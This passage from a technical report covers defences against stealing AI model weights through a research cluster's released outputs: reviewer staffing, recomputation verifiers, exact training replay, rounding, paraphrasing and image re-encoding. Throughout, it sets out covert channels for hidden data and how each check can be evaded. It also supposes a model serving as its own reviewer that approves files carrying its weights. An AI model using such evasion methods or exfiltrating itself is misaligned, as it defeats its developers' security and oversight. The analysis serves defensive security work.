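### How many reviewers the example cluster would need

Based on OpenSAFELY's figures, a reviewer who spends six hours a day on this work can check roughly 180 files, assuming a request for five files takes 10 minutes, or two minutes per file. The table shows how many reviewers the example cluster would need on duty each day.

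| Files to review | Files per day | One reviewer per file | Two reviewers per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, at about 42 per run per hour | 1,000,000 | 5,556 | 11,111 |
| Random 1% of these | 10,000 | 56 | 111 |
| All, at one per run per hour | 24,000 | 133 | 267 |
| Random 1% of these | 240 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Five per run per day | 5,000 | 28 | 56 |

If reviewers work five days a week and the cluster runs for seven, the developer needs to employ 1.4 times as many reviewers as it needs on any one day. If planted tests make up 10% of a reviewer's work, the reviewer spends 36 minutes a day checking 18 planted files.

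Reviewing only the files that a detector flags would take less work. At a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, a million files would produce 1,000 false alarms, which six reviewers could handle at two minutes each. But a suspicious file probably deserves more attention than an ordinary one, and at 30 minutes each, the same alarms would need 83 reviewers.

Sampling works well against theft that people can see. Suppose an attacker adds an unapproved column to 1,000 files, reviewers check a random 1% of all files, and they notice the column 70% of the time. The chance that all 1,000 files escape notice is

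(1 − 0.01 × 0.7)^1,000 ≈ 0.09%

Even if reviewers noticed the column only 27% of the time, as with the rarest items in the phone game, the chance would be about 7%. The guard has to choose the sample at random so the attacker can't tell which files people will read.

Reviewers who check 1% of the files would miss a secret small enough for one file, such as an encryption key, 99 times out of 100. Even checking every file wouldn't reveal changes that people can't see, so a sensible attacker would hide the weights in the noise of ordinary outputs.

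### Requiring two people to approve a release

If each reviewer misses 30% of visible problems and their mistakes are independent, two reviewers together miss 9%. In practice, two people with the same training often overlook the same things. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which adding a second searcher reduced the tendency to miss rare targets and another in which it didn't. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that the two searchers in the unsuccessful experiment worked together on the same task. OpenSAFELY's checkers work independently, which gives the second checker a better chance of noticing what the first missed.

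Requiring two approvals for a release also makes bribery harder, because an attacker who has recruited one reviewer still has to get the file past the other. The guard should assign reviewers at random and never let the person who requested an output approve it. These rules protect against a dishonest reviewer even when a second opinion adds little accuracy, but two honest reviewers can still approve a file with stolen weights hidden in the last digits of its numbers.

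Having two people approve each release doubles the cost of review, which is already a burden in health research. *SACRO*, a project description by its British funder, DARE UK, calls checking by two experts a significant expense and a possible bottleneck. The developer could require two-person approval only for new kinds of output, pictures, and unusually large files, and let the guard release routine loss files automatically.

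### AI reviewers

A language model could read every file and compare it with the job's settings, the stated reason for the request and the researcher's earlier outputs. If each file takes 2,000 tokens to read, 24,000 files a day would take 48 million tokens. RAND cited a computing cost in 2024 of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, which works out to under $240 a day. Human review would require 133 people on duty.

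An AI reviewer can also examine digits and pixels that people can't, but in 2026 tests by Yan and Murawaki and by Sun and colleagues, detectors often failed on well-hidden text and unfamiliar pictures. Those detectors were specialized, so the tests don't show how well a general-purpose model could judge whether a release makes sense. SACRO's success at Grampian doesn't show this either, because the software applied fixed privacy rules to statistical results and nobody was trying to deceive it.

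Language models are particularly vulnerable to deception when they act as reviewers, because an attacker can put text in a log or a model's answer to influence the decision. An attacker with a copy of the reviewing model could also test many versions of a file inside the cluster and send only one that passes. If the model in the cluster is trying to copy itself out and is also the reviewer, it might approve a file that contains its own weights. The developer should therefore use a different model for review, run it outside the cluster and keep its weights away from the attacker.

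SACRO's developers wanted their software to act as "an extra pair of eyes" for staff, and an AI reviewer could have a similar role. It could hold back suspicious files for a person to examine, but could not approve anything the guard's fixed rules forbid. People would also check a random sample of the files it passed, including planted tests, to measure how often it missed visible problems. If it missed none of 300 planted files, the AI developer could be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 1% of problems of that kind.

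## Checking outputs by computing them again

Repeating the calculation on a second computer can show whether run 412 really produced a loss of 2.3471 or whether an attacker changed it from 2.3479, which neither a detector nor a reviewer can determine. This is how Lampson's masking remedy would work here.

Known inputs completely determine many research outputs. A language model's answer, for example, depends on the weights, the prompt, the sampling settings and the seed, the number that fixes the software's random choices. A trusted machine, called the verifier, can repeat the calculation and compare the results. If honest runs always matched exactly, the verifier would detect any change an attacker made to an answer to hide data in it. In practice, honest runs differ slightly, which engineers call non-determinism, and an attacker can hide data in those differences.

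### Recomputing a language model's answers

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, by Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, describes a verifier for companies that sell a model's answers. A trusted server logs every prompt and answer, along with the seed and the versions of the model and the code. The verifier reruns the model on a random sample of these records. The attacker must not be able to predict which records will be sampled. Security staff then investigate any large discrepancies between the logged and recomputed answers.

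The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer through the model in one pass, which gives the model's scores for the next token at every position. It doesn't generate the answer again, because a single different token would change everything after it. The single pass is also three to ten times faster than generating the answer.

Many systems choose each token by adding a random number to the model's score for every possible token and taking the highest total. The seed fixes those random numbers, so the verifier can recreate them. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use this in a measure called Token-DiFR. It compares the token the verifier would have chosen, t̂, with the token the cluster sent, t*:

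δ = (ℓ[t̂] + T × g[t̂]) − (ℓ[t*] + T × g[t*])

Here ℓ is the model's score for a token, g is the random number, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice. If the tokens match, δ is zero. A small δ means the two tokens were nearly tied, so a rounding difference could have changed the choice, but a large δ is suspicious. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and the rest usually had only two or three candidates.

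Rinberg and colleagues use this comparison to estimate the likelihood that an honest run with the same seed would have produced the token. They assume that rounding shifts the scores by small, normally distributed amounts. The verifier flags tokens whose likelihood falls below a threshold.

The seed makes this check stricter than a perplexity filter. Without it, the verifier could only check that an answer was plausible, so an attacker could hide as much data as the full entropy of honest answers allows. Comparing values from inside the network doesn't solve this problem, because an attacker can write any text and then calculate the internal values that go with it, as Karvonen and colleagues point out.

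### The limit on what an attacker can send

Rinberg and colleagues describe the theft as a game. The attacker's software receives a seed σ and a random string X of n bits, which stands in for the weights, and writes a response of at most ℓ tokens. The warden, which also has the seed, either flags the response or lets it through. If the response gets through, the receiver tries to reconstruct X, and the attacker wins only if every bit is right. Guessing wins with probability 2^(−n). A warden is (α, ε)-secure if it flags honest responses with probability at most α and no attacker's probability of winning exceeds 2^(−n) by more than ε.

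Suppose the warden accepts a response only if its average surprise, −log₂ of the likelihood per token, is at most τ bits. Every accepted response of ℓ tokens then has a probability of at least 2^(−ℓτ) in an honest run with that seed. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so there are at most 2^(ℓτ) such responses, and

ε ≤ (2^(ℓτ) − 1) / 2^n

A response of ℓ tokens, with a threshold of τ bits per token, can carry at most ℓτ bits. For 500 tokens and a threshold of 0.1 bits per token, the limit is 50 bits. An attacker who tried to send 60 bits would succeed at most once in 1,024 attempts.

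The same theorem gives a limit on false positives, but the limit is too loose to be useful. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the limit on α falls below 100% only when τ is about 17 bits per token, and at that threshold the attacker can send almost anything. The false-positive rate therefore has to be measured experimentally.

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real chats, with answers of up to 500 tokens. At each position, they counted the tokens that the verifier would accept. For example, if it would accept four, the attacker can send at most 2 bits there. They also added a middle class of tokens that fail the likelihood test but are among the model's eight highest-scoring candidates. An attacker could put 3 bits in each of these, so the guard must keep them as rare as in honest text, where they made up less than 0.5% of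 tokens.

For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, recomputation would limit the attacker to less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum of about 17 bits per token, or less than about 0.085 bits. Theft would be at least 200 times slower than if the attacker could send gibberish at the maximum rate. A perfect perplexity filter would already limit the attacker to about 0.4 bits per token in exam answers, and compared with that filter, recomputation would slow theft about fivefold. In the example cluster, hiding 62.5 GB in the full answers would take about eight years instead of 625 days.

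An attacker who chooses the prompts might hide more data per token, because some prompts may produce more near-ties than ordinary chats do. The amount would be smaller if the receiver doesn't know the seed. If 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one, the limit on hidden data, under some further assumptions, is little more than 0.02 bits per token.

The paper's abstract gives the main result's false-positive rate as 10⁻², or 1%, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent, or 0.01%. The charts show the rate in percent, so the abstract is probably missing a percent sign. The rate applies to each token. If errors are independent, about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain a flagged token at a rate of 0.01%, compared with more than 99% at a rate of 1%. Even at 0.01%, the example cluster, which produces two billion answer tokens a day, would have 200,000 false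 positives daily. The guard would have to combine the flags from many answers before raising an alarm, and Rinberg and colleagues deliberately leave open how to do that.

### Why honest runs differ

Honest runs differ because computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit format. Adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 from left to right gives 1. But adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,503, which the format can't represent. The computer rounds it to −65,504, so the final result is 0.

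The graphics processors (GPUs) that run AI models split long sums into parts and then add the parts together. The order of addition depends on the chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests the chip is handling together), and it slightly affects the total. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

Much of this variation comes from the conditions a model runs under. Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt 1,000 times with the same seed, and found that about 5% of the points in the resulting texts had more than one continuation. When they ran a small Llama model on their own equipment, only 0.2% did. A research cluster is more like their own equipment, because the developer chooses the hardware and can run evaluations in batches of a fixed size.

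The verifier should also use the same kind of equipment as the cluster. When Karvonen and colleagues let their verifier tolerate differences between GPU types, it could not reliably detect a small change in the sampling temperature of Qwen3-30B-A3B. With matching equipment, it could reliably detect the change after a few thousand tokens.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) eliminated the variation in nearly all tests. With unmodified software, repeated runs matched in every bit if they used the same GPU model, software versions, number format, division of the model among GPUs, and batch size. The exceptions involved a few routines for compressed weights, in which parts of the GPU add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Most of the conditions for a match stay the same while a model is running, so the cluster only has to record one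 extra whole number at each step, the batch size.

Cankaya also wrote a program that predicts the GPU's rounding decisions on an ordinary processor. It exactly reproduced 71 million intermediate values from one part of a small Qwen model. A verifier could therefore use completely different hardware from the cluster, which makes it harder for one attacker to compromise both. But the emulation is slow. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 texts of 6,000 tokens a day would take at least 30 server processors for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. The program covers only Nvidia chips, and it doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and include most frontier models. The work won a Best Paper award at a workshop of the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference.

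Exact matching matters most for small secrets. At 0.085 bits per token, a 500-token answer can carry about 42 hidden bits, so a 256-bit encryption key could leave the cluster in about six answers that all pass the likelihood test. If the verifier requires every bit to match, the attacker can't change a single token without failing the check.

### How many outputs to check

If the verifier checks a random share p of the outputs and the thief alters m of them, the chance that it checks at least one altered output is

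1 − (1 − p)^m

| Outputs altered | 1 in 10,000 checked | 1 in 1,000 checked | 1 in 100 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 99.995% | Almost 100% |

The number of answers a thief must alter depends on how much data the thief takes, not on how quickly. In the example cluster, a thief who chose every token freely could put about 1 KB in each answer and would have to alter 59 million answers to send 62.5 GB. The cluster produces four million answers a day. Even if the verifier checked only four a day, it would almost certainly check an altered one before the thief finished. This would be true even if the thief spread the theft over ten years. Hiding less in each answer would make each altered answer harder to recognize, but the thief would have to alter more of them.

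The formula holds only if the verifier recognizes every altered output it checks. If it recognizes only a fraction d, the chance of catching the thief is 1 − (1 − pd)^m. A few odd tokens may have an innocent cause, so the developer may want more than one suspicious output before acting. Rinberg and colleagues calculated that if 1% of messages contain hidden data, a random sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one such message, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100.

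If the verifier checks answers only after they leave, a thief can get some data out before being caught. With one check per million answers and 1 KB per answer, the thief would get out about 1 GB on average before a check caught one. That is less than 2% of the compressed model but more than enough for any password or key. A research cluster could instead check every answer before release. Because checking answers is three to ten times faster than writing them, this would take a tenth to a third of the computing power used to write them.

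### Replaying parts of a training run

A loss curve follows from the starting weights, the training data and the code, so a verifier can recompute it too. Repeating a months-long run would take as much compute as the original. The verifier can instead start from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's complete state, and replay a short segment.

Training metrics have to match the replay exactly to leave the attacker no room to alter them, because the attacker hides data in the last digits. If honest replays agreed on all but the last 4 of the 16 noise bits in each metric, the attacker could still use those 4 bits, and stealing the compressed model would take about two weeks instead of 3.6 days.

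Srivastava, Arora and Boneh replayed training exactly on three types of GPU (*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, 2024). The trainer calculates with extra precision, rounds each intermediate result, and records the direction of rounding so that the auditor can round the same way. This made training 1.2 to 1.4 times slower and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times slower. For GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, the rounding records took up about 20 MB per training step.

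A dishonest trainer also has a little freedom in what it writes in the rounding records. When a value lies almost exactly halfway between two permitted numbers, the trainer can record either direction, and the auditor will round the same way. Srivastava and colleagues found that the auditor had to correct its rounding 20 to 25 times per step, which suggests that a dishonest trainer could hide about that many bits in each step.

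Newer methods don't need such records. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter language model so that anyone can replay any training step and get identical bits, even on a different type of chip. Their software adds numbers in the same order on every machine, which slows it somewhat. The order of the training text depends only on the seed and the list of data files, so a single computer can reproduce a step that originally ran on a whole cluster. They published a checkpoint for every 100 steps.

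Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, designed an audit for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular purpose). The company first commits to its training records by publishing cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that would change if anyone edited the records. The auditor then chooses which training steps to replay, so the company can't predict the choice when it commits. In separate experiments, they replayed 2,100 steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and their prototype rejected false loss reports. These tests used a form of fine-tuning that trains only small adapters, so they don't show how the method would perform on a frontier model's full training.

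To save work, Xia and colleagues also tried replaying mainly the steps with unusual losses or weight changes. For two kinds of tampering, this cut audit time by 49% and 67% compared with random sampling. For a third, in which the altered steps looked normal, the audit took 38% longer. A thief who changes only the noise digits leaves the loss curve looking normal, so random sampling is the better choice for detecting hidden weights.

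Exact replay would need very little computing power in the example cluster. Suppose each run saves a checkpoint every 100 steps and a step takes ten seconds. The noise digits of one segment can hold 200 KB, so a thief has to alter 312,500 segments to take 62.5 GB. If the verifier replays one segment in 10,000, or about nine a day, the chance that it never picks an altered segment is about 3 in 100 trillion. On average, the thief would get about 2 GB out before the verifier first picked an altered segment.

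Storage is the larger burden. A run that trains a 1 TB model and saves a checkpoint every 1,000 seconds writes at least 86 TB a day. Most of this can be deleted soon afterwards, but only after the verifier has chosen which segments to check.

Exact replay also limits how the developer can train. Cankaya notes that some common training routines add numbers in an unpredictable order. Deterministic alternatives exist, and frontier developers already prefer them because they make training more stable and easier to reproduce.

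### Scores, plots, pictures and logs

An evaluation score follows from the model's answers and the program that marks them, so once the verifier has checked the answers, it can calculate the score itself. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists the marking program among the things to record for an exact replay, along with others such as the prompt template, the order of requests and the state of the software's cache. Even a complete record doesn't guarantee that a replay will match, but it helps engineers find out why one failed.

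Plots don't need a separate check, because the guard can draw them from verified numbers. Generated sample images are determined by the weights, the prompt and the seed, just as text is, but the experiments described here didn't test image generators.

A verifier cannot check temperatures, power readings, wall-clock times or some crash reports by computing them again. It can repeat a crash caused by a programming error, but not one caused by a faulty chip. The guard has to remove detail from data that cannot be checked, or limit how much of it leaves.

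The table shows how long hiding 62.5 GB would take if the verifier checked every output. The middle column assumes 0.085 bits per token for answers and four varying bits for metrics.

| Output | Inspection only | Recomputation with small honest differences | Exact recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 metrics per run | 3.6 days | 14 days | Never |
| Full answers | 625 days | 8 years | Never |
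| Times, power and temperatures in logs | 156 days | 156 days | 156 days |

### What an attacker can do without altering an output

"Never" in the table applies only to an attacker who alters outputs after the calculation. An attacker who influences the inputs can leak data in outputs that the verifier reproduces exactly.

In the simplest case, an attacker who can choose among 1,024 seeds can send up to 10 bits through the choice, and the resulting answer passes every check. Rinberg and colleagues therefore require a trusted source of seeds and a limit on restarts, so that attackers can't keep trying until they get the answer they want. An attacker can also send data through the choice of prompts, batch sizes, learning rates and the order of the training data, so the developer should fix as many of these as possible before the job starts.

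Code is more dangerous, because an attacker can add a metric to a training program and define it as the value of one particular weight. The verifier runs the same program, gets the same number and approves it. If all 1,000 metrics reported weights, the example cluster would send out 34.6 GB of them a day and leak the entire 62.5 GB compressed model in under two days. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't protect against a model that reveals its weights as intended behavior. Recomputation shows only that the cluster ran the program on record, so someone also has to check what that program reports.

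Checkpoints, the saved states of a run, create a similar problem. Xia and colleagues point out that if someone tampers with one, the steps after it can still be correct calculations from the wrong starting point. A verifier that replays only those steps won't detect the tampering. It also has to sample the steps that led up to each checkpoint, back to a starting state that the developer trusts.

The record of inputs and outputs must also be accurate. The guard can log the outputs reliably because it handles them, but the inputs come from inside the cluster. If the attacker can edit the record of those inputs afterwards, they can replace the real prompt or seed with one that fits the altered output. The developer can prevent this by storing approved code, data lists and seeds outside the cluster before each job begins, and by keeping hashes of every checkpoint in a log that nobody can edit.

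Finally, the verifier needs a copy of the weights, so an attacker could steal them from there too. Rinberg and colleagues suggest keeping the verifier's code simple, having separate teams run several verifiers, and letting almost nothing out except the verdict. Sending one pass-or-fail bit for each of the example cluster's four million daily answers would release 0.5 MB a day, while sending a single daily verdict would release one bit.

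A zero-knowledge proof lets someone confirm a calculation without repeating it or seeing its secret inputs, so in principle it would remove the need for that second copy. But proving one 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would have taken about 41 days, according to work that Karvonen and colleagues cited in 2025.

A developer that relies on recomputation therefore has to review code as well as outputs. Reviewers can spot a metric that copies a weight far more easily than a changed last digit, because they can read the metric's definition in the code. But researchers change their programs all the time, and every change that affects what a job reports would need approval before the job could run.

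## Rewriting outputs before they leave

Recomputation cannot check physical measurements such as temperature or power readings, and it needs a second copy of the weights. A guard can instead alter every output so that hidden data doesn't get through intact, even if nobody suspects it is there. This guard is the active warden in the prisoners' problem. Altering every output raises no false alarms, but files with no hidden data also lose some detail.

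### From postal censors to minimal requisite fidelity

*On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) describes twentieth-century postal censors who deleted the X's from lovers' letters, moved the hands of watches in shipments and reworded telegrams. When one censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", the recipient replied "is father dead or deceased?", evidently because the exact word mattered more than the news.

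Anderson and Petitcolas reasoned that a warden who understands the data as well as the sender does can sometimes block hidden messages completely by replacing everything inessential with noise. This works if the essential part separates cleanly from the rest, but in a photograph it often doesn't. If the sender can alter a small share of the picture without visible harm, so can the warden, but the warden doesn't know which parts the sender chose and can only slow the message down.

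In *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003) built an active warden for network traffic and introduced the term "minimal requisite fidelity" for a level of detail that is "both acceptable to end users and destructive to covert communications". Network protocols define what each field means, so they could be highly confident of removing certain covert channels entirely. Images have no such definition, so a warden for images can remove only detail that people won't miss.

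The columns of a loss file have a definite meaning, but no specification defines how many digits of a loss matter. The developer has to work that out from the decisions researchers make with the number.

### Rounding numbers

Suppose the reported loss for run 412 is 2.348917 and the guard releases it as 2.35. The guard would release the same number for any loss between 2.345 and 2.355, so 10,000 six-decimal values become one. This removes log₂ 10,000 bits, or about 13.3.

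How much remains depends on whether the attacker has to imitate honest data. The table assumes that the guard accepts losses from 0 to 20 and that an honest loss varies unpredictably with a standard deviation of 0.01.

| | Six decimals | Two decimals |
|---|---|---|
| Possible values | 20,000,001 | 2,001 |
| Bits if the attacker chooses any value | 24.3 | 11.0 |
| Bits if the value has to look honest | 15.3 | 2.0 |

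If all 1,000 metrics in the example cluster behaved like this loss, an attacker imitating honest data would need 29 days to take the 62.5 GB compressed model, up from 3.8 days without rounding. An attacker who used all 11 bits would need only 5.3 days, but the reported losses would then jump around between 0 and 20, which a very simple detector would flag. Rounding therefore works much better when combined with a detector.

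Rounding to two decimals would turn a learning rate of 0.0003 into 0.00, so the guard should keep a set number of significant digits for very small values. Rounding also hides real differences in metrics that vary very little. If two runs have steady losses of 2.348 and 2.352, both will read 2.35 at every step, and averaging the rounded values won't separate them.

The guard can avoid some of this loss of precision by averaging values before rounding them. An average training loss over 100 steps, released to three decimals, can carry at most 14.3 bits, compared with 1,097 bits for 100 separate losses released to two decimals. The researcher gets a more precise trend but may miss a brief spike. If an engineer needs to know whether two runs match exactly, a program inside the cluster can compare them and release a yes or no.

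### Why noise slows a leak without stopping it

The guard could also add random noise to the outputs. Suppose this flips each hidden bit with probability *e*. The receiver can then recover at most

C = 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e)

bits of message for each bit sent. This is Shannon's formula for a noisy channel. An attacker can get close to the limit with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that the receiver can rebuild the message even though some bits arrive wrong.

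The table applies the formula to the 16 noise bits in each of the example cluster's metrics.

| Hidden bits flipped | Capacity left per bit | Days to carry 62.5 GB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3.6 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 6.8 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 19 |
| 45% | 0.007 | 500 |
| 50% | 0 | Never |

Capacity reaches zero only when the guard flips each bit with 50% probability, which is equivalent to replacing it with a random one. Replacing the digits completely is therefore far better than adding noise to them. Random digits are no use to the researcher, so the guard may as well delete them by rounding.

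Noise added to the whole number has a similar weakness. *Informed stego-systems in active warden context* (2008) treats an active warden as a source of normally distributed noise. For such noise the capacity per value is

C = ½ log₂ (1 + S/N)

where S is the variance of the attacker's changes and N is the variance of the guard's noise. The loss's own natural variation doesn't count towards N, because the attacker can see it and allow for it. Petrov and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, for normally distributed data, the receiver's ignorance of the original costs the sender nothing.

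If the attacker's changes have a standard deviation of 0.01 and the guard's noise has one of 0.1, the capacity falls to about 0.007 bits per value. Sending out 62.5 GB through all 1,000 metrics would then take 22 years, but a researcher would have to average about 100 times as many steps to see the loss as clearly as before. If the noise distorted the loss only as much as rounding to two decimals does, the capacity would be about 1.85 bits per value, only slightly less than the 2 bits that rounding leaves. Rounding also caps the capacity at 11 bits, whereas an attacker can overcome noise by making larger changes.

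Part of a hidden message can survive even strong interference. Anderson and Petitcolas considered an attacker and a guard who could each alter the same small share of the data. More than a third of the pieces of the message escaped damage, enough for an error-correcting code to work. The guard does better if the attacker and receiver share no secret key. Li and Craver (2011), in *A square-root law for active wardens*, found that the number of errors needed to disrupt such a message grows no faster than the square root of the amount of cover data, so spreading the message more thinly makes it easier to destroy. However, an attacker who planned the theft in advance would probably have agreed on a key with the receiver.

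### Plots, log fields and file structure

A plot is the easiest output to rewrite, because the guard can redraw it from the numbers behind it. The new plot can carry no more data than those numbers, about 1.4 KB for a thousand losses at two decimals. The researcher can use only the chart types the guard can draw. Titles and axis labels need to come from the approved job settings, or the attacker could hide data in them.

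In logs, the guard can overwrite any field whose exact value the reader doesn't need. For the 200-character line described earlier, it could make these changes:

| Field | Replacement | Bits before | Bits after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | The guard's own counter | 122 | 0 |
| Time in microseconds | The guard's own clock | 20 | 0 |
| Power reading | Rounded to 10 watts | 13 | 3.5 |
| Temperature | Unchanged | 4 | 4 |

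Rewriting reduces each log line's capacity for hidden data from 159 bits to 7.5, so getting 62.5 GB out through these logs would take more than two years instead of 36 days. The attacker could still encode data in the timing of each line's arrival at the guard.

Engineers can no longer put events on different machines in exact order, which they sometimes need to do when a run crashes. The original log can stay inside the cluster, with a table that links the guard's counter to the real identifiers. The guard can handle error messages in the same way, releasing a code from a fixed list, such as "out of memory", while an engineer who needs the full text reads it on a computer inside the secure area. This works worst for unfamiliar errors, because the list has no code for them.

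Security companies sell software that rebuilds whole files, a technique called content disarm and reconstruction. The software takes a file apart, keeps the parts that policy allows and builds a new file from them, much as the guard did with run 412's loss file. It is mainly meant to remove malicious code from incoming documents, but it also removes comments, padding and invisible objects. Researchers may lose interactive charts, layers and embedded data tables. Like the guard's other structural controls, rebuilding doesn't remove data hidden in the legitimate content.

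### Pictures

The guard can re-encode pictures, usually as JPEGs, which discards fine detail that people hardly notice. The best evidence on what survives comes from watermarking, because designers try to make watermarks that survive re-encoding. *SpecGuard* (2025) reports that 97% of its watermark's bits survived being sent through WhatsApp.

Two other sets of tests used larger messages. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) compares existing systems on pictures of 768 by 512 pixels. In *High-Capacity Robust Watermarking Technology for High-Resolution Images* (2026), Wu, Qian and colleagues put 4 KB into pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The last column applies the formula for flipped bits, assuming independent errors.

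| Hidden bits per picture | JPEG quality | Bits read correctly | Bits recoverable with error correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 75 | 98.8% | About 230 |
| 1,024 | 75 | 78.9% | About 260 |
| 32,768 | 50 | 98.5% | About 29,000 |

After error correction, the 1,024-bit system would deliver slightly more data than the 256-bit one, even though it gets a fifth of its bits wrong. A maker that reports only how many hidden messages its guard damaged could therefore give a very misleading impression.

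If the example cluster's 240,000 daily sample pictures were all 1,024 pixels square and carried 29,000 bits each, they could carry the compressed model out in about 72 days. Shrinking the pictures to half size doesn't help much, since Wu and colleagues still read about 97% of the bits correctly afterward. Their pictures showed traces of the changes that encode the bits when magnified, so a detector might catch them.

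Cropping has less predictable effects. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, several systems did no better than chance after pictures were cropped to a quarter of their area, while one still got 96.4% of its bits right. Such a crop would also remove most of what the researcher wanted to see.

A skilled attacker could probably do better than any of these systems. *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) found that JPEG compression at quality 50 reduced the capacity of three leading systems by only 3 to 12%. It attributes the systems' low capacity to design choices, and reports raising it from 256 bits to 656 without enlarging the network. Petrov and colleagues calculated a theoretical minimum capacity under heavy compression, which stayed between 26,273 and 27,020 bits for a picture of 256 by 256 pixels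 when they varied the compression strength. Flipping a picture left to right changes nearly every pixel but removes no capacity.

Some researchers have tried to remove hidden data more thoroughly. In *Image Sterilization to Prevent LSB-based Steganographic Transmission*, Paul and Mukherjee (2010) cleaned 76 to 91% of the pixels altered by one simple hiding method. If cleaning randomized the hidden bits in those pixels, 0.6 to 4% of the method's capacity would remain. *PixelSteganalysis* (2019) calls complete removal of a hidden picture "very difficult" in practice.

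More recent methods use a neural network to redraw the picture. *SUDS* (2023) uses a network that compresses and rebuilds images, and *Sanitizing Hidden Information with Diffusion Models* (2023) uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. Neither method requires knowing how the attacker hid the data, an advantage over the detectors that failed on unfamiliar methods. But a network trained to produce clean pictures might also remove the flaws that a researcher wants to study in a new image generator's output.

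The size of the released file sets a firmer limit than any of these tests. If the guard compresses each small picture to 10,240 bits, as the strongest compressors cited by Petrov and colleagues can, the picture cannot carry more than that, whatever method the attacker uses. All 240,000 pictures could then carry at most 307 MB a day, so removing 62.5 GB would take at least 203 days.

### Model-written text

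For text, the guard can have a second language model rewrite each answer in its own words. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) includes instructions for such a paraphraser to keep every fact and every expression of doubt, but replace the wording, sentence structure, punctuation and spacing.

*Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023) tested paraphrasing against several ways of hiding data. Paraphrasing almost always left fewer than 2 hidden bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. At that rate, the example cluster's 8 GB of daily answers could carry 3 MB of hidden data a day, and stealing 62.5 GB would take about 57 years. The entropy of the original answers, before paraphrasing, would allow the same theft in 625 days.

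However, that experiment tested only some hiding methods, so it doesn't prove a limit on how much hidden data can survive. *Conceptual Steganography* (Zhou and May, 2026) found that hidden data can survive a strong paraphraser better when it doesn't depend on the choice of words. A paraphraser that knew what to look for removed much of this advantage. Data hidden in the facts also survives, because the paraphraser has to preserve them. For example, a single whole-number percentage can carry almost 7 bits.

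Paraphrasing is affordable, but it can distort research results. Rewriting two billion tokens would cost less than $10,000 a day at the 2024 computing cost that RAND cited. In the 2023 tests, rewriting barely changed scores on mathematics problems but lowered scores for general instructions by 8%. A researcher comparing two versions of a model could easily mistake a loss that size for a real difference. Paraphrasing is also a poor choice for computer code, where a small change can break a program, and for any study of a model's style. The developer can instead grade the original answers inside the cluster, then release the scores with a few rewritten examples.

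Summarizing an answer removes more hidden data than rewriting it at full length. Even if an attacker controlled every word of a 30-token summary, it could carry only about 510 bits, compared with 8,500 for a 500-token answer. The guard should run the rewriting model on trusted hardware with fresh random numbers, whichever method it uses. Otherwise, an attacker with a copy of that model could predict exactly how it would rewrite each answer.

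### The Secure Gateway Device

The Secure Gateway Device, which Cankaya and colleagues proposed in April 2026 for checking AI treaties, shows how far rewriting network traffic can go. It would sit on every link between a data center and the outside world, at a point where the traffic is unencrypted. Neither side trusts the other's equipment, because the data center's operator might want to smuggle out the results of forbidden work and the inspectors might want to steal the operator's secrets.

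The device overwrites every part of a packet's header that the sender could choose. It sets padding to zeros and replaces port numbers, which identify the program a packet belongs to, with random ones. When a machine in the data center opens a connection, it usually picks one of about 28,000 ports, and that choice can carry almost 15 bits. The device keeps a table of the old and new numbers so that replies still reach the right program.

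Some fields have to be random, because an outsider who could predict them might hijack a connection. But whoever supplied the random numbers could hide a message in them. The operator and the inspectors therefore each commit to a number before either reveals it, and the device combines the two so that neither side can steer the result. An AI developer that trusts its own guard could use a single random number generator, although two from different suppliers would protect it if an attacker had tampered with one.

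The device then holds the packets and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most of the information in their timing. It also hashes their contents and sends the hash to the inspectors, who can later ask the operator for the original data, check it against the hash and recompute the work. Optical splitters let both sides watch the device's output without being able to interfere with it.

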